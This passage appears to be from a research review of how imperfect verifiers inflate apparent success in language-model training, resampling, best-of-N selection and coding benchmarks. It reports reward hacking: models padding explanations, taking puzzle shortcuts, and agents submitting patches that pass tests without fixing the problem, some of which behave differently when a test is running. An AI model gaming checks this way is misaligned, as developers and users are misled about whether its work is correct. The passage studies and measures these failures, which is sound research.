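The two padding runs, which used the sufficiency proxy, ended an average of 0.218 below the runs with the exact reward. Most of this gap arose because the exact-reward runs improved by 0.140, while the padding runs fell only 0.078 below the starting level. A developer who compared the padding model only with its earlier self would therefore have seen about a third of the gap.

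None of these scores can be converted into a cost ratio, because an average of 0.667 could mean that two thirds of the explanations were perfect and the rest worthless, or that all of them were partly right. Calculating a ratio would require a threshold score above which an explanation counts as a success.

The study's replication gives stronger support for the kinds of outcome than for their size. The researchers rewrote the training program for different hardware and ran it with two models and several technical settings. The sufficiency proxy led to a lower true score than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, and in seven the difference exceeded two standard errors. Padding, saturation and the harmless errors also recurred. But the shortfall in true score ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, far below the original 0.218. The researchers tested several technical explanations for the smaller shortfall,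 such as numerical precision and the number of adjustable parameters, but none accounted for it.

Selection error is therefore more useful for predicting the kind of problem than its severity. A formula fitted to the original runs predicted damage of 0.311 for the sufficiency proxy in the first replication, but the actual damage was 0.084. For the verifier that checked only the decision word, the formula predicted 0.389, but the actual damage was 0.033. Selection error also needs to be read together with the signed gap. The sufficiency proxy and the 15 percent noise had similar selection errors, but only the sufficiency proxy, which scored explanations too generously, led to padding.

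Even an exact oracle depends on which formula it computes. On five real policies that the models had not seen, the padding model had the highest average F1 score of the six models, although the differences were within sampling error. Some of these policies have only three features, so citing nearly all of them lowers precision only slightly. The program calculates F1 correctly, but F1 may not be the right measure of a good explanation in such cases.

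The gap also grew in a study that measured true success less exactly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two model judges that graded medical answers during training. With the weaker judge, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the end of training.

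### Why did only some of the gaps grow?

Other results count against the explanation that Zhang's models were too small and weak to exploit their tests. A 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, only slightly larger than Zhang's, learned to exploit planted errors within about 50 steps. The model that Moya and colleagues trained to copy hints had only 0.5 billion parameters. In the train puzzles, the smaller GPT-5 models took more shortcuts, partly because they more often failed to find a rule. But GPT-5 also failed on half of the hardest puzzles, and it took a shortcut on only one of those 125 failed puzzles. GPT-5 mini at high effort took a shortcut on 42 percent of the hardest puzzles it failed, and GPT-5 nano on about 76 percent.

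Zhang's measurements of larger models suggest that the standing gap doesn't depend much on size either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed the original MBPP tests on 95.4 percent of attempts, and 15.0 percent of those passes failed the extended tests. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the figures were 85.0 and 13.6 percent. For the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model, 15.3 percent of passes failed the extended tests.

This happens because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of them pass the verifier. The original tests accepted about 18 percent of the small model's wrong programs during training but about 76 percent of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Zhang did not check how many of the larger models' apparent errors came from faults in the extended tests, so the true shares may be lower.

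Training length explains more, but the total number of outputs is not enough to explain the difference. Each of Zhang's runs produced about 6,400 programs with no growth in errors, while each padding run produced only 1,200 explanations and showed padding within the first third. But Zhang's runs covered only two problems per step, so each of the 250 problems came up about three times. An error that works on a single problem therefore had few chances to earn a reward, while padding could earn one on every explanation.

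Longer training can still matter when an error is learnable. The gap in the train puzzles appeared only after about 250 steps. In the access-control study, training a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, for 300 steps instead of 150 increased its padding, but the padding still did no measurable damage.

The same study suggests that a model must be reasonably competent before padding does harm. Damage here is the difference in final score between a run trained on the sufficiency proxy and one trained on the exact reward. When Phi-3.5-mini started from a better initial version, the damage rose from 0.017 to 0.087, mostly because the exact-reward run's score rose from 0.672 to 0.764. The padding model's score changed little, from 0.655 to 0.677. The better starting version lost more under the flawed reward because it had more to gain from an accurate one.

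The most convincing explanation is that the size of the gap depends on whether the model can learn the error as a general habit. Citing extra features works for every access decision, and listing the trains works for every puzzle. Both were also easy for the models, since the explanations already cited five or six features at the start of training and the puzzles state every train's direction. The accepted errors in Python, however, are mostly failed attempts at particular problems, and a mistake about brackets in one problem doesn't help with capital letters in another.

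The starting share of errors explains less. On Zhang's leaky problems, nearly half of the accepted programs were wrong. This is close to the share at which correctness fell from the start in Moya and colleagues' simulations, but the errors in Zhang's experiment did not grow.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* provides the best-controlled support for this explanation because it varied the planted error while keeping the model, task and training length fixed. Errors that the model could trigger with a common phrase spread to nearly every answer. A systematic false positive that was practically impossible to exploit slowed training, which otherwise followed its usual course. These were artificial errors in an arithmetic task. For natural errors, the explanation rests on comparing studies that also differ in model, task and training method. It is also unclear whether Zhang's models would have learned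 the individual wrong programs if they had seen each problem hundreds of times.

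## What happens when a model samples until the verifier accepts?

The gap between acceptance and correctness can also widen without training. Suppose a system samples answers to each question until the verifier accepts one, then returns that answer. Over a mixed set of tasks, acceptance rises towards 100 percent as the system draws more samples from the same model and checks them with the same verifier, but correctness levels off well below that.

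### One task, then two

Take a single task with acceptance rate a and genuine success rate g, and assume that attempts are independent. To deliver a correct answer on attempt k, the system needs k − 1 rejections followed by a genuine success, which has probability (1 − a)^(k−1)·g. Adding these up for a limit of N attempts gives

P(the system delivers a correct answer) = (g/a)·[1 − (1 − a)^N]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts something within N attempts. It rises towards 1 as N grows, so allowing more retries makes the user more likely to get an answer. The other factor, g/a, equals 1 − q and does not depend on N, so a delivered answer is right with probability 1 − q whether it came from the first attempt or the thousandth.

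On a single task, retries don't change the average number of attempts per genuine success. Suppose each attempt is accepted with probability a, and is both accepted and correct with probability g. With retries, the system needs 1/a attempts on average to get an accepted answer, and a fraction g/a of those answers are correct, so a genuine success takes 1/g attempts on average, the same as without retries. Retries change the ratio of attempts per genuine success to attempts per accepted answer only when tasks differ in difficulty.

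Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. A model solves an easy task on 90 percent of attempts and a hard task on 1 percent. On the easy task, 99.4 percent of accepted answers are right. On the hard task, the verifier accepts 5.95 percent of attempts, and 16.8 percent of those are right. The table gives averages over the two tasks when the system stops at the first acceptance.

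| Attempts allowed per task | Accepted | Correct | Correct with an exact verifier | Attempts per accepted answer | Attempts per genuine success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.2% | 45.5% | 45.5% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 72.9% | 53.6% | 54.8% | 6.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 58.1% | 81.7% | 8.9 | 15.4 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 58.1% | 100% | 9.0 | 15.4 |

The acceptance rate overstates correctness by less than three points with one attempt per task and by 42 points with unlimited retries. The cost ratio rises from 1.06 to 1.72 between the two.

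This happens because retries shift attempts to the task where an accepted answer is least likely to be a genuine success. On average, the system makes 1.1 attempts at the easy task and 16.8 at the hard one before the verifier accepts, so the hard task's share of all attempts rises from half to 94 percent. Each genuine success on the hard task takes an average of 100 attempts.

A developer can't predict this ceiling from the share of errors among accepted first attempts. In the example, 5.7 percent of the answers accepted on a first attempt are wrong, compared with 41.9 percent of those accepted under unlimited retries. The hard task hardly affects the first figure because few first attempts at it are accepted, but under unlimited retries it supplies half of the accepted answers.

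The same shift affects training data that developers collect by sampling many solutions and keeping those that pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that drawing more samples per problem yields passing solutions to more problems with very low pass rates, and these solutions are more likely to be wrong.

### The limits of resampling

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave the first full account of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They took models of different strength, collected programs that passed the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, and ran them against much larger test suites. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger suites more often.

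A weak model therefore cannot always catch up with a strong one by making more attempts. Even with unlimited attempts, it stays behind if its accuracy among accepted answers, averaged over tasks, is lower than the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. In the two-task example, any model that is right on 60 percent of first attempts beats the weaker model with unlimited retries. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not reach GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy by resampling.

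Stroebl and colleagues assume that a program is correct if it passes the larger suite, and argue that the gap would only grow if this were false. This argument holds for bugs the larger suite misses but not for correct programs it wrongly fails, and Zhang's audit confirmed only about half of the apparent errors on MBPP. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP tasks on which every accepted program from every model failed the larger suite. This should have eliminated the worst of the faulty tests, though probably not all.

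They also asked how many attempts a user should allow if wrong answers do harm. For each HumanEval task, they drew 200 programs and shuffled them 1,000 times. A correct delivered program earned one point, a wrong one lost a fixed number of points, and delivering no program scored zero. The score ignored the amount of computing used. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they examined, and with a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. Across their settings, the best limit was often below 10.

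A simple model in their appendix explains why the optimum comes so early. Its parameters match Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval: 58 percent of tasks are easy and solved on 87 percent of attempts, the rest are hard and solved on 13 percent, and the verifier accepts a quarter of wrong programs. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. The figures below follow from those parameters, and each row assumes the verifier has rejected all earlier attempts.

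| Attempt | Probability that the task is hard | Next program is accepted and correct | Next program is accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 83% | 25.7% | 18.6% |
| 3 | 97% | 15.2% | 21.2% |

If an error does as much harm as a success does good, the user should stop after two rejections, because a third attempt is more likely to deliver an error than a success.

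The low optimum depends on the penalty for wrong answers and on the model. If wrong answers carry no penalty and computing is free, another attempt can never reduce the share of tasks for which a correct answer is delivered, as the formula above shows. For the Code Llama and Command models, errors increased more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best limit on attempts was much higher when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed.

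### Why a small trial can mislead

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the formula for a slightly different procedure, which draws all N answers and returns a random one of those the verifier accepts. The proof gives every answer a random arrival time. Picking at random among the accepted answers is then the same as picking the earliest accepted one, so the result matches retrying until acceptance. Retrying uses less compute because it stops at the first acceptance. In a simulation based on competitive programming problems, it achieved the same success as a fixed number of attempts with 5 to 25 percent less compute.

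Iyengar also shows that false acceptances reduce correct deliveries by at most N times the average rate of accepted errors, h, compared with a verifier that accepts no wrong answers. The verifier therefore looks nearly perfect when N is small. In the two-task example, the loss is only 1.2 points with ten attempts per task but 23.6 points with 100.

Real tasks vary enough in difficulty that repeated sampling succeeds less often than the average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition problems from MATH on an average of 27 percent of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96 percent of the time. Iyengar found that they did so only 61 percent of the time, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

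How soon the ceiling appears depends on the verifier. Iyengar used small trials to forecast success at up to 8,192 attempts, using both the formula and a power law, which keeps rising. With a simulated verifier that accepted some wrong answers, the formula was off by 1.9 points on average and the power law by 7.6. With the programming problems' public tests, the errors were 2.1 and 2.8 points. On most of the problems those tests accept no wrong programs, so much less of the growth came from false acceptances. The formula also assumes that attempts at a task are independent, which would not hold if the model produced near-duplicate answers.

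Iyengar found that the false positive rate on HumanEval rose with ability, from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured q, which falls with ability. The two findings can both be true because stronger models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes pass, as with the larger models Zhang tested.

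Asking a model judge several times and taking the majority verdict might seem to be a way to raise the ceiling. It works only if the majority vote improves the ratio of wrong to correct answers accepted. Let F_k and T_k be the shares of wrong and correct answers that a majority of k calls accepts. Compared with a single call, k calls lower the ceiling when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

Iyengar tested this with eight judges, choosing one at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.052 and of correct answers by 1.026, and the ceiling dropped for 61 percent of the problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes mostly confirmed the mistake. On GPQA, the extra calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and correct deliveries rose by 4.8 points at 64 attempts.

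### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In mathematics, an answer key cannot detect a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions whose final answers matched the key. The readers marked a solution as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, misapplied a theorem, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept, but ignored slips that didn't affect the result. In one example, a model had to maximise a quantity over all quadratics that stay between −1 and 1 on an interval. It assumed the quadratic's values at three points without justification and got the correct answer, 17.

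As the number of samples rose, accuracy by the answer key and accuracy by human review both generally improved, but the gap between them remained. For one model tested on three datasets, a larger share of the answers that matched the key had faulty reasoning on harder problems.

The gap was larger for pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N answers matches the key, and so measures acceptance within N attempts. On AIME problems, pass@N was far above the accuracy of a single answer chosen by a reward model, but human review removed much of that advantage. One reason may be that AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing at random 256 times would match the key at least once on 23 percent of problems.

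Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to produce long chains of reasoning, so their error rates may not apply to current reasoning models.

### Sharing retries among tasks

Retrying until the verifier accepts gives the hardest tasks the most attempts, which can waste a limited budget even if the verifier is perfect. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) considers attempts that a developer assigns in advance. If a model solves a task with probability r on each attempt, the probability that attempt k + 1 is the first to solve it is r(1 − r)^k, which is highest when r = 1/(k + 1). A fourth attempt is therefore most likely to produce the first success on a task that the model solves a quarter of the time, and unlikely to do so on one that it nearly always or almost never solves.

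When a verifier removes solved tasks from the pool, a developer who knows nothing about the remaining tasks can do no better than try them in turn. Records of how often a related model solved each task help considerably. On the hardest set, Bae used them to choose which task to try next and raised the share solved from 14 to 27 percent. The gain remained when the verifier rejected 20 percent of correct answers but almost disappeared when it accepted 5 percent of wrong ones. False acceptances do more damage because they end work on unsolved tasks, whereas a false rejection only requires another attempt.

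Coding agents follow a similar procedure when they revise a program until their own tests pass. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, found that 73.8 percent of stages ended with the agent's tests passing. Only 52.7 percent of those stages passed the hidden tests, so counting them all as successes would overstate the number of successes among them by a factor of about 1.9. Of the stages that ended with the agent's tests failing, 45.2 percent still passed the hidden tests, so passing the agent's tests was only weak evidence of success.

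In another study, *Done, But Still Working* (2026), continuing after a pass rarely helped. Of the runs in which one agent passed a test of its own, 25 to 34 percent had a faulty fix at that point, but only 2 to 6 percent later reached a correct one. Stopping at most of the false passes would therefore not have lost a correct fix. The retry formula does not apply exactly to such agents, because each revision builds on the previous one.

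Errors can also accumulate over a long task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each of which depends on the last, and retries each step until a verifier accepts it. If 5 percent of accepted steps are wrong, independently of one another, all 20 are right only 36 percent of the time. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) include accepted errors and retries in a general theory of what agents cost to run. They stress that an agent may commit to a wrong step before anyone can detect it.

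### Choosing the highest score

With best-of-N selection, the share of correct deliveries can fall as N grows, because the system has more chances to find a wrong answer that the verifier overrates. If the system instead retries until the verifier accepts, that share can level off with more attempts but can't fall.

Cobbe and colleagues reported such a fall in 2021, before reasoning models existed. They trained a verifier to score solutions to school mathematics problems and returned the highest-scoring one. Accuracy improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then declined. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They generally sampled 100 solutions per problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same rise and fall on GSM8K, the problem set Cobbe and colleagues introduced.

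*Proof-Carrying Cognition* gives a simple model of how much an imperfect score is worth. Let G be an answer's true quality and P its score, both with a standard normal distribution, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²)·Z

where Z is random noise unrelated to the score. Choosing the highest P reveals nothing about Z, so the noise averages zero in the chosen answer, and its expected quality is ρ times the expected maximum of N scores. An exact verifier would obtain the whole of that maximum. A verifier with correlation ρ therefore keeps a fraction ρ of the gain from choosing among N answers. With ρ = 0.5, a system needs about 31 answers to match what an exact verifier achieves with four.

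In this model, more answers always help. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* reports worse results from its experiments, which searched for short programs that produced given outputs. The verifier scored programs using a regression on which instructions they contained. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with true quality, but choosing among 4,096 candidates with it achieved only 0.32 of the exact verifier's result. In an earlier version with a smaller set of possible programs, the quality of the chosen program peaked near 512 candidates and was lower at 2,048.

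The likely reason is that the regression systematically overrated programs with certain instructions, whether or not they worked, and a search through thousands of candidates finds many such programs. A correlation also describes the whole pool, whereas the choice depends only on the few highest scores. By contrast, model judges that read code without running it gave scores that had a correlation of only 0.12 with true quality, but they kept 0.74 of the gain from 32 candidates because they ranked the best programs well. A correlation based on ranks predicted the judges' results with a median error of about 4 percent, but was less accurate for the regression.

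A judge can greatly overrate a program even when the model that wrote it wasn't trying to deceive. For each problem, researchers took 32 ordinary programs and picked the one that a judge overrated most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's score for these programs exceeded the true score by 0.53 on average. When the researchers told a model to write deceptive programs instead, the judge underrated them by 0.21. This comparison exaggerates the danger of selection, because a system in use has only the judge's score and can't tell which program is most overrated. Also, most of the programs written to deceive actually worked.

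Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain when best-of-N declines. Rank a model's answers to a question by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the probability that an answer at rank u is correct. The probability that the chosen answer is correct is

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·N·u^(N−1) du

As N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) shifts towards the top of the ranking. With 64 answers, about half the weight is on the top 1 percent. V can therefore fall only if Q falls somewhere, and at large N, whether V falls depends on whether the very highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them.

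Whether the highest-scoring answers are good depends on how often the verifier makes extreme errors. If its errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, extreme ones are so rare that a very high score still indicates a good answer, and more candidates keep helping. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, where extreme ones are somewhat more common, the benefit levels off. If extreme errors are much more common, the highest scores come mostly from error, and the chosen answer ends up no better than a random one. It can be worse than random if the verifier's errors are largest on bad answers.

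Such declines were rare in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in public data and found failures at the top of the ranking only in code generation. But that data had only 32 answers per question, so it could not show a decline at larger N. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per problem, they found one clear decline on MATH-500, when a reward model was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four answers and dropped by six points.

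Whether it is better to choose an answer by score or by acceptance depends on the task. In Iyengar's comparison, the answer with the highest combined score from a set of verifiers was correct on 86 to 93 percent of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81 percent for a random choice among answers that the judges accepted. On GPQA, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 49 percent for a single judge call.

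## How do auditors find accepted answers that are wrong?

An auditor applies a second, stricter check to answers that a verifier has accepted. The share of answers that this check flags usually differs from q, the share that are wrong, because the second check also makes mistakes. Among accepted answers,

q = flagged share × (fraction of flagged answers that are wrong) / (fraction of wrong answers that the audit flags)

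Suppose an audit flags 20 percent of accepted answers as wrong, three quarters of its flags are correct, and it catches half of the wrong answers. The correct flags cover 15 percent of accepted answers, so q, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 30 percent. The flagged share is a lower bound on q if every flag is correct, and an upper bound if the audit catches every wrong answer. Few published audits show that either condition holds.

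Most of the evidence comes from programming, where an auditor can run an accepted program again on new inputs.

### Adding stricter tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task gives a model a project's code and a description of a problem, and the model must write a patch (a change to the code) that solves the problem. The verifier runs the project's tests, including those the developers added with their own patch, which serves as the reference solution.

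*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write more tests for these tasks in two stages. The first, coverage-driven stage looks for relevant code that no test runs. A model writes initial tests and loosens any that demand incidental details of the reference, such as the exact wording of an error message. A program then traces which lines affect the patched lines or depend on them, and records which of those lines the tests run. The model writes further tests for the lines not yet run.

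A test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault, so in the second stage a model writes mutants, which are altered versions of the reference patch that still pass the original tests. A majority of three model verdicts determines whether each mutant is relevant to the problem and whether it is equivalent to the reference. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, the model writes another test to catch it. If an equivalent mutant fails a test, that test is too specific, and the model loosens it.

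In one task, a patch had to give a database password to a program that accepts only text. The original tests used only text passwords, so 25 patches passed even though they would fail if the password were a number.

Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 accepted patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78 percent. The top system's score fell from 78.80 to 62.20 percent, and it dropped to fifth place. If the true q were 19.78 percent, the cost ratio across these systems would be about 1.25.

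| Tests added | Tasks where an accepted patch now fails | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Initial tests only | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With coverage-driven tests | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With mutation-driven tests as well | 251 | 14.56 points |

Most of the effect came from asking a model for more tests. Coverage added little, probably because the initial tests already ran most of the relevant code without checking its results closely enough.

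Stricter tests can also reject valid work. The researchers inspected the tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 tasks whose tests required details specific to the reference. They repaired these tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2 percent of the total. The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false negative rate of 10.6 percent, but this is a share of tasks. The share of correct patches that the tests wrongly rejected is unknown.

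### Tasks that can be passed wrongly and fixes that are wrong

Rajan measured both the share of tasks whose tests would accept some wrong patch and the share of accepted patches that are wrong. These two measures are easy to confuse.

For each of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Rajan told a model to write a patch that passes the tests without solving the problem. Rajan counted a passing patch as wrong only if it behaved differently from the reference patch. To check this, another model wrote a script for each task that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan compared the two patches' results.

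Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of the 49 tasks, or 22.4 percent. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8 percent, averaged over three runs. Some of the patches worked only for the values in the tests, and others behaved differently when a test was running. The tests were the same for both models, so the rate depends on the model doing the search as well as on the tests.

Comparing patches with the reference changed the results considerably. The first version of the study, which some papers still quote, reported about 28.6 percent for Sonnet 4, but three of the 14 tasks behind that figure turned out to accept only the reference fix. Both models had also seen the first 30 lines of the reference patch. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5 found a wrong patch for only 32.0 percent of tasks. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the reference, even though it was told to avoid a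 real solution.

These rates tend to be too low, because a better search may find wrong patches for more tasks. They may also be too high, because a patch that behaves differently may still be valid. Counting only differences on inputs that the problem description mentions lowers the rates to 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5. None of these figures is an estimate of q, because a model that is trying to solve the task may never write such a patch.

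Across 134 public submissions, systems passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass with an incorrect patch 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. This is weak evidence that models often pass tasks with incorrect patches, because the gap was almost as large, 27.1 points, for all the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass, whether its patch was correct or not. Those tasks are mostly just easier to pass. A modest additional effect remained after pooling three runs.

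The second measure is the model review described earlier, which classified 6.9 percent of 873 accepted fixes in an agent's training data as wrong. Across reviews, the figure ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 percent. This measure slightly overestimates q for that dataset because the sample left out fixes identical to the reference.

Rajan found lower rates in two other public training sets. In R2E-Gym, 16.7 percent of 485 accepted fixes differed from the reference on an input that the problem description mentions, and 5.4 percent were judged wrong on review. In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, 9 of 384 (2.3 percent) were judged wrong. That rate would rise to 4.4 percent if every case flagged by only one of the two screening models were also wrong.

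### Writing tests for each accepted patch

SWE-ABS writes its tests before examining any agent's patch, so it has to predict what mistakes agents will make. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead audits each accepted patch separately. A language model lists the requirements in the task description, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. *TestJack* keeps a test only if the reference solution passes it and the accepted patch fails it. A second model then rejects the test if it requires something the task description doesn't.

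If most of the audited models ignore a requirement that is only implied, the method attributes the failure to an unclear description and does not count it against the patch. The rule is reasonable, but it means that a real mistake is not counted if most models make it.

Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 passing runs by recent models and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4 percent. In one refuted run, the patch saved image locations to a database column that it had never created, but the benchmark's only test checked an earlier step.

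| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE has one of the highest rates even though it uses new tasks and tests written to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from existing projects. The figure for SWE-Marathon covers only two tasks.

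On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS, which caught only 9.9 percent of the runs that their own audit had refuted. But on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-ABS rejected 19.78 percent of accepted patches, while TestJack rejected only 7.6 percent of a different set. The newer model that TestJack audited may have made fewer mistakes, or the SWE-ABS tests may still reject some valid patches.

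Auditing every run is expensive. A cheaper version audits up to three runs per task and applies the resulting tests to the task's other runs. It recovered 72.4 percent of the full audit's refutations at 15.4 percent of the cost, which implies that the full audit cost about $9 per run. However, the cheaper version refuted 63.6 percent of all passing runs, and the full audit agreed with only about half of those refutations. In one task, all 30 passing runs failed a test of a setting whose meaning the task description had left open.

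Rajan also audited DeepSWE and got a very different result. Of 1,344 accepted patches from five leading models, only 12 (0.9 percent) were judged wrong.

| Stage of Rajan's audit | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted patches compared with the reference | 1,344 | 100% |
| Different result on a stated requirement | 542 | 40.3% |
| Judged wrong by both of two models | 47 | 3.5% |
| Confirmed as wrong by a stricter model review | 12 | 0.9% |

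The share with a different result in Rajan's audit, 40.3 percent, is close to TestJack's 43.5 percent, so much of the disagreement seems to come from how the two audits judged those differences. TestJack's second model decides whether a test is fair, and TestJack refutes any patch that fails a fair test, while Rajan's reviewers decide whether the patch itself is wrong. Their last review left 15 of the 47 cases undecided. The comparison is not exact because the audits also covered different runs and benchmark versions.

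This disagreement matters to developers because the cost ratio on DeepSWE is 1.77 if q is 43.5 percent but 1.01 if q is 0.9 percent. The lower figure is probably too low. When Rajan ran the tests written for the 12 wrong patches on all 437 accepted patches for the same tasks, another 19 failed, and nobody had reviewed those. The higher figure may count some valid patches as wrong. Language models made the final judgments in both audits. A human review of a few hundred of the disputed patches would settle much of the question.

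### When an audit rejects valid work

Two correct patches can behave differently, so *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 39 sources, treats a difference from the reference only as a reason to look more closely. In PatchDiff, an earlier study that Yao and colleagues cite, reviewers could confirm that only 28.6 percent of the differing patches they examined were incorrect, and they could not judge most of them either way.

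Wu and colleagues also decline to average error rates from different studies. Some studies sample all accepted patches and others sample mainly suspicious ones, so their percentages have different denominators.

The original tests can be too strict as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8 percent they checked features that the description didn't mention. One test required a function name that wasn't in the description.

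These percentages apply only to tasks that a model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16 percent of the whole benchmark, but the true share may be higher because the engineers didn't review the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The audit also counted tests that are too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4 percent of tasks, while a review by AI agents and a researcher found 4.1 percent. Both figures are shares of tasks, so they cannot be used as values of q.

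Auditors find accepted errors by starting from passing attempts. Those who start from failed attempts mostly find correct work that the verifier rejected. SWE-bench Verified has both problems. *SWE-ABS* and *TestJack* subtract accepted errors from their corrected scores but do not add back correct patches that the original tests rejected. The corrected scores are therefore better estimates of g, the rate of answers that are both accepted and correct, than of how often the model is right.

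Tests written by models need particular care, since 61.9 percent of the model-written repair tests in Rajan's study rejected the correct fix. SWE-ABS and TestJack both run new tests on the reference solution to avoid this problem. But if the reference solution itself violates a requirement, the auditor will discard a valid test for that requirement.

A test can also accept the reference solution and still miss the wrong patch it was written to catch. In Rajan's study, a model judge predicted whether each test would catch its wrong patch. Running the tests could settle 61 of the positive predictions, and only 31 of those were correct. In one version of the experiment, the judge classified seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

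### Answers whose status is known in advance

Auditors can avoid disputes over correctness by testing a verifier on answers they have constructed to be certainly right or certainly wrong. These tests show how the verifier handles particular kinds of answer, but not how often a model gives such answers.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) uses fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs. A generator alters answers in known ways and gives each one to a loose verifier and a strict one. Any wrong answer that only the loose verifier accepts points to a check it lacks. The strict verifiers accepted no wrong answers, while the loose ones, which had deliberate faults, accepted 83 percent of wrong mathematical answers, 87 percent of wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56 percent of wrong programs.

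Those rates describe only Ray's own examples, since the study supplied both the faults and the answers that trigger them. In a smaller but more informative test of existing software, Math-Verify, a common open-source answer matcher, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten mentioned the correct value but did not present it in the required final form, so a developer who doesn't require that form might not count them as errors. Another matcher rejected all ten. Neither matcher rejected any of the 40 correct answers, though Ray warns that strict verifiers may accept fewer formats.

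A third tool rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it could not read any of them. Counting these as correct rejections would have made a useless check look perfect, so audits should count unreadable answers separately.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, also constructs correct answers, by making changes that cannot alter an answer's meaning, such as adding a full stop. If a verifier accepts the original and rejects the rewritten version, the rejection is certainly a mistake, so nobody has to judge it. Four common matchers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of these rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of one matcher's failures, and these should be easy to fix.

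Auditors find false acceptances with rewrites that do change an answer's meaning. These rewrites exposed the off-by-one fault mentioned earlier. The matcher tolerates a relative error of 0.01 percent, so it accepts answers that are off by one only when the correct number is 10,000 or larger. The average false positive rate of 16 percent on these answers would have hidden that threshold.

Rajan applied a similar method to 40 scientific tasks, corrupting the reference outputs by rescaling them, adding noise or deleting values. Five of the automatic graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. An AI agent that tried to find shortcuts had completed attempts on four of those five tasks and passed none. Testing graders with deliberately corrupted outputs can therefore reveal weaknesses that an agent searching for shortcuts misses.

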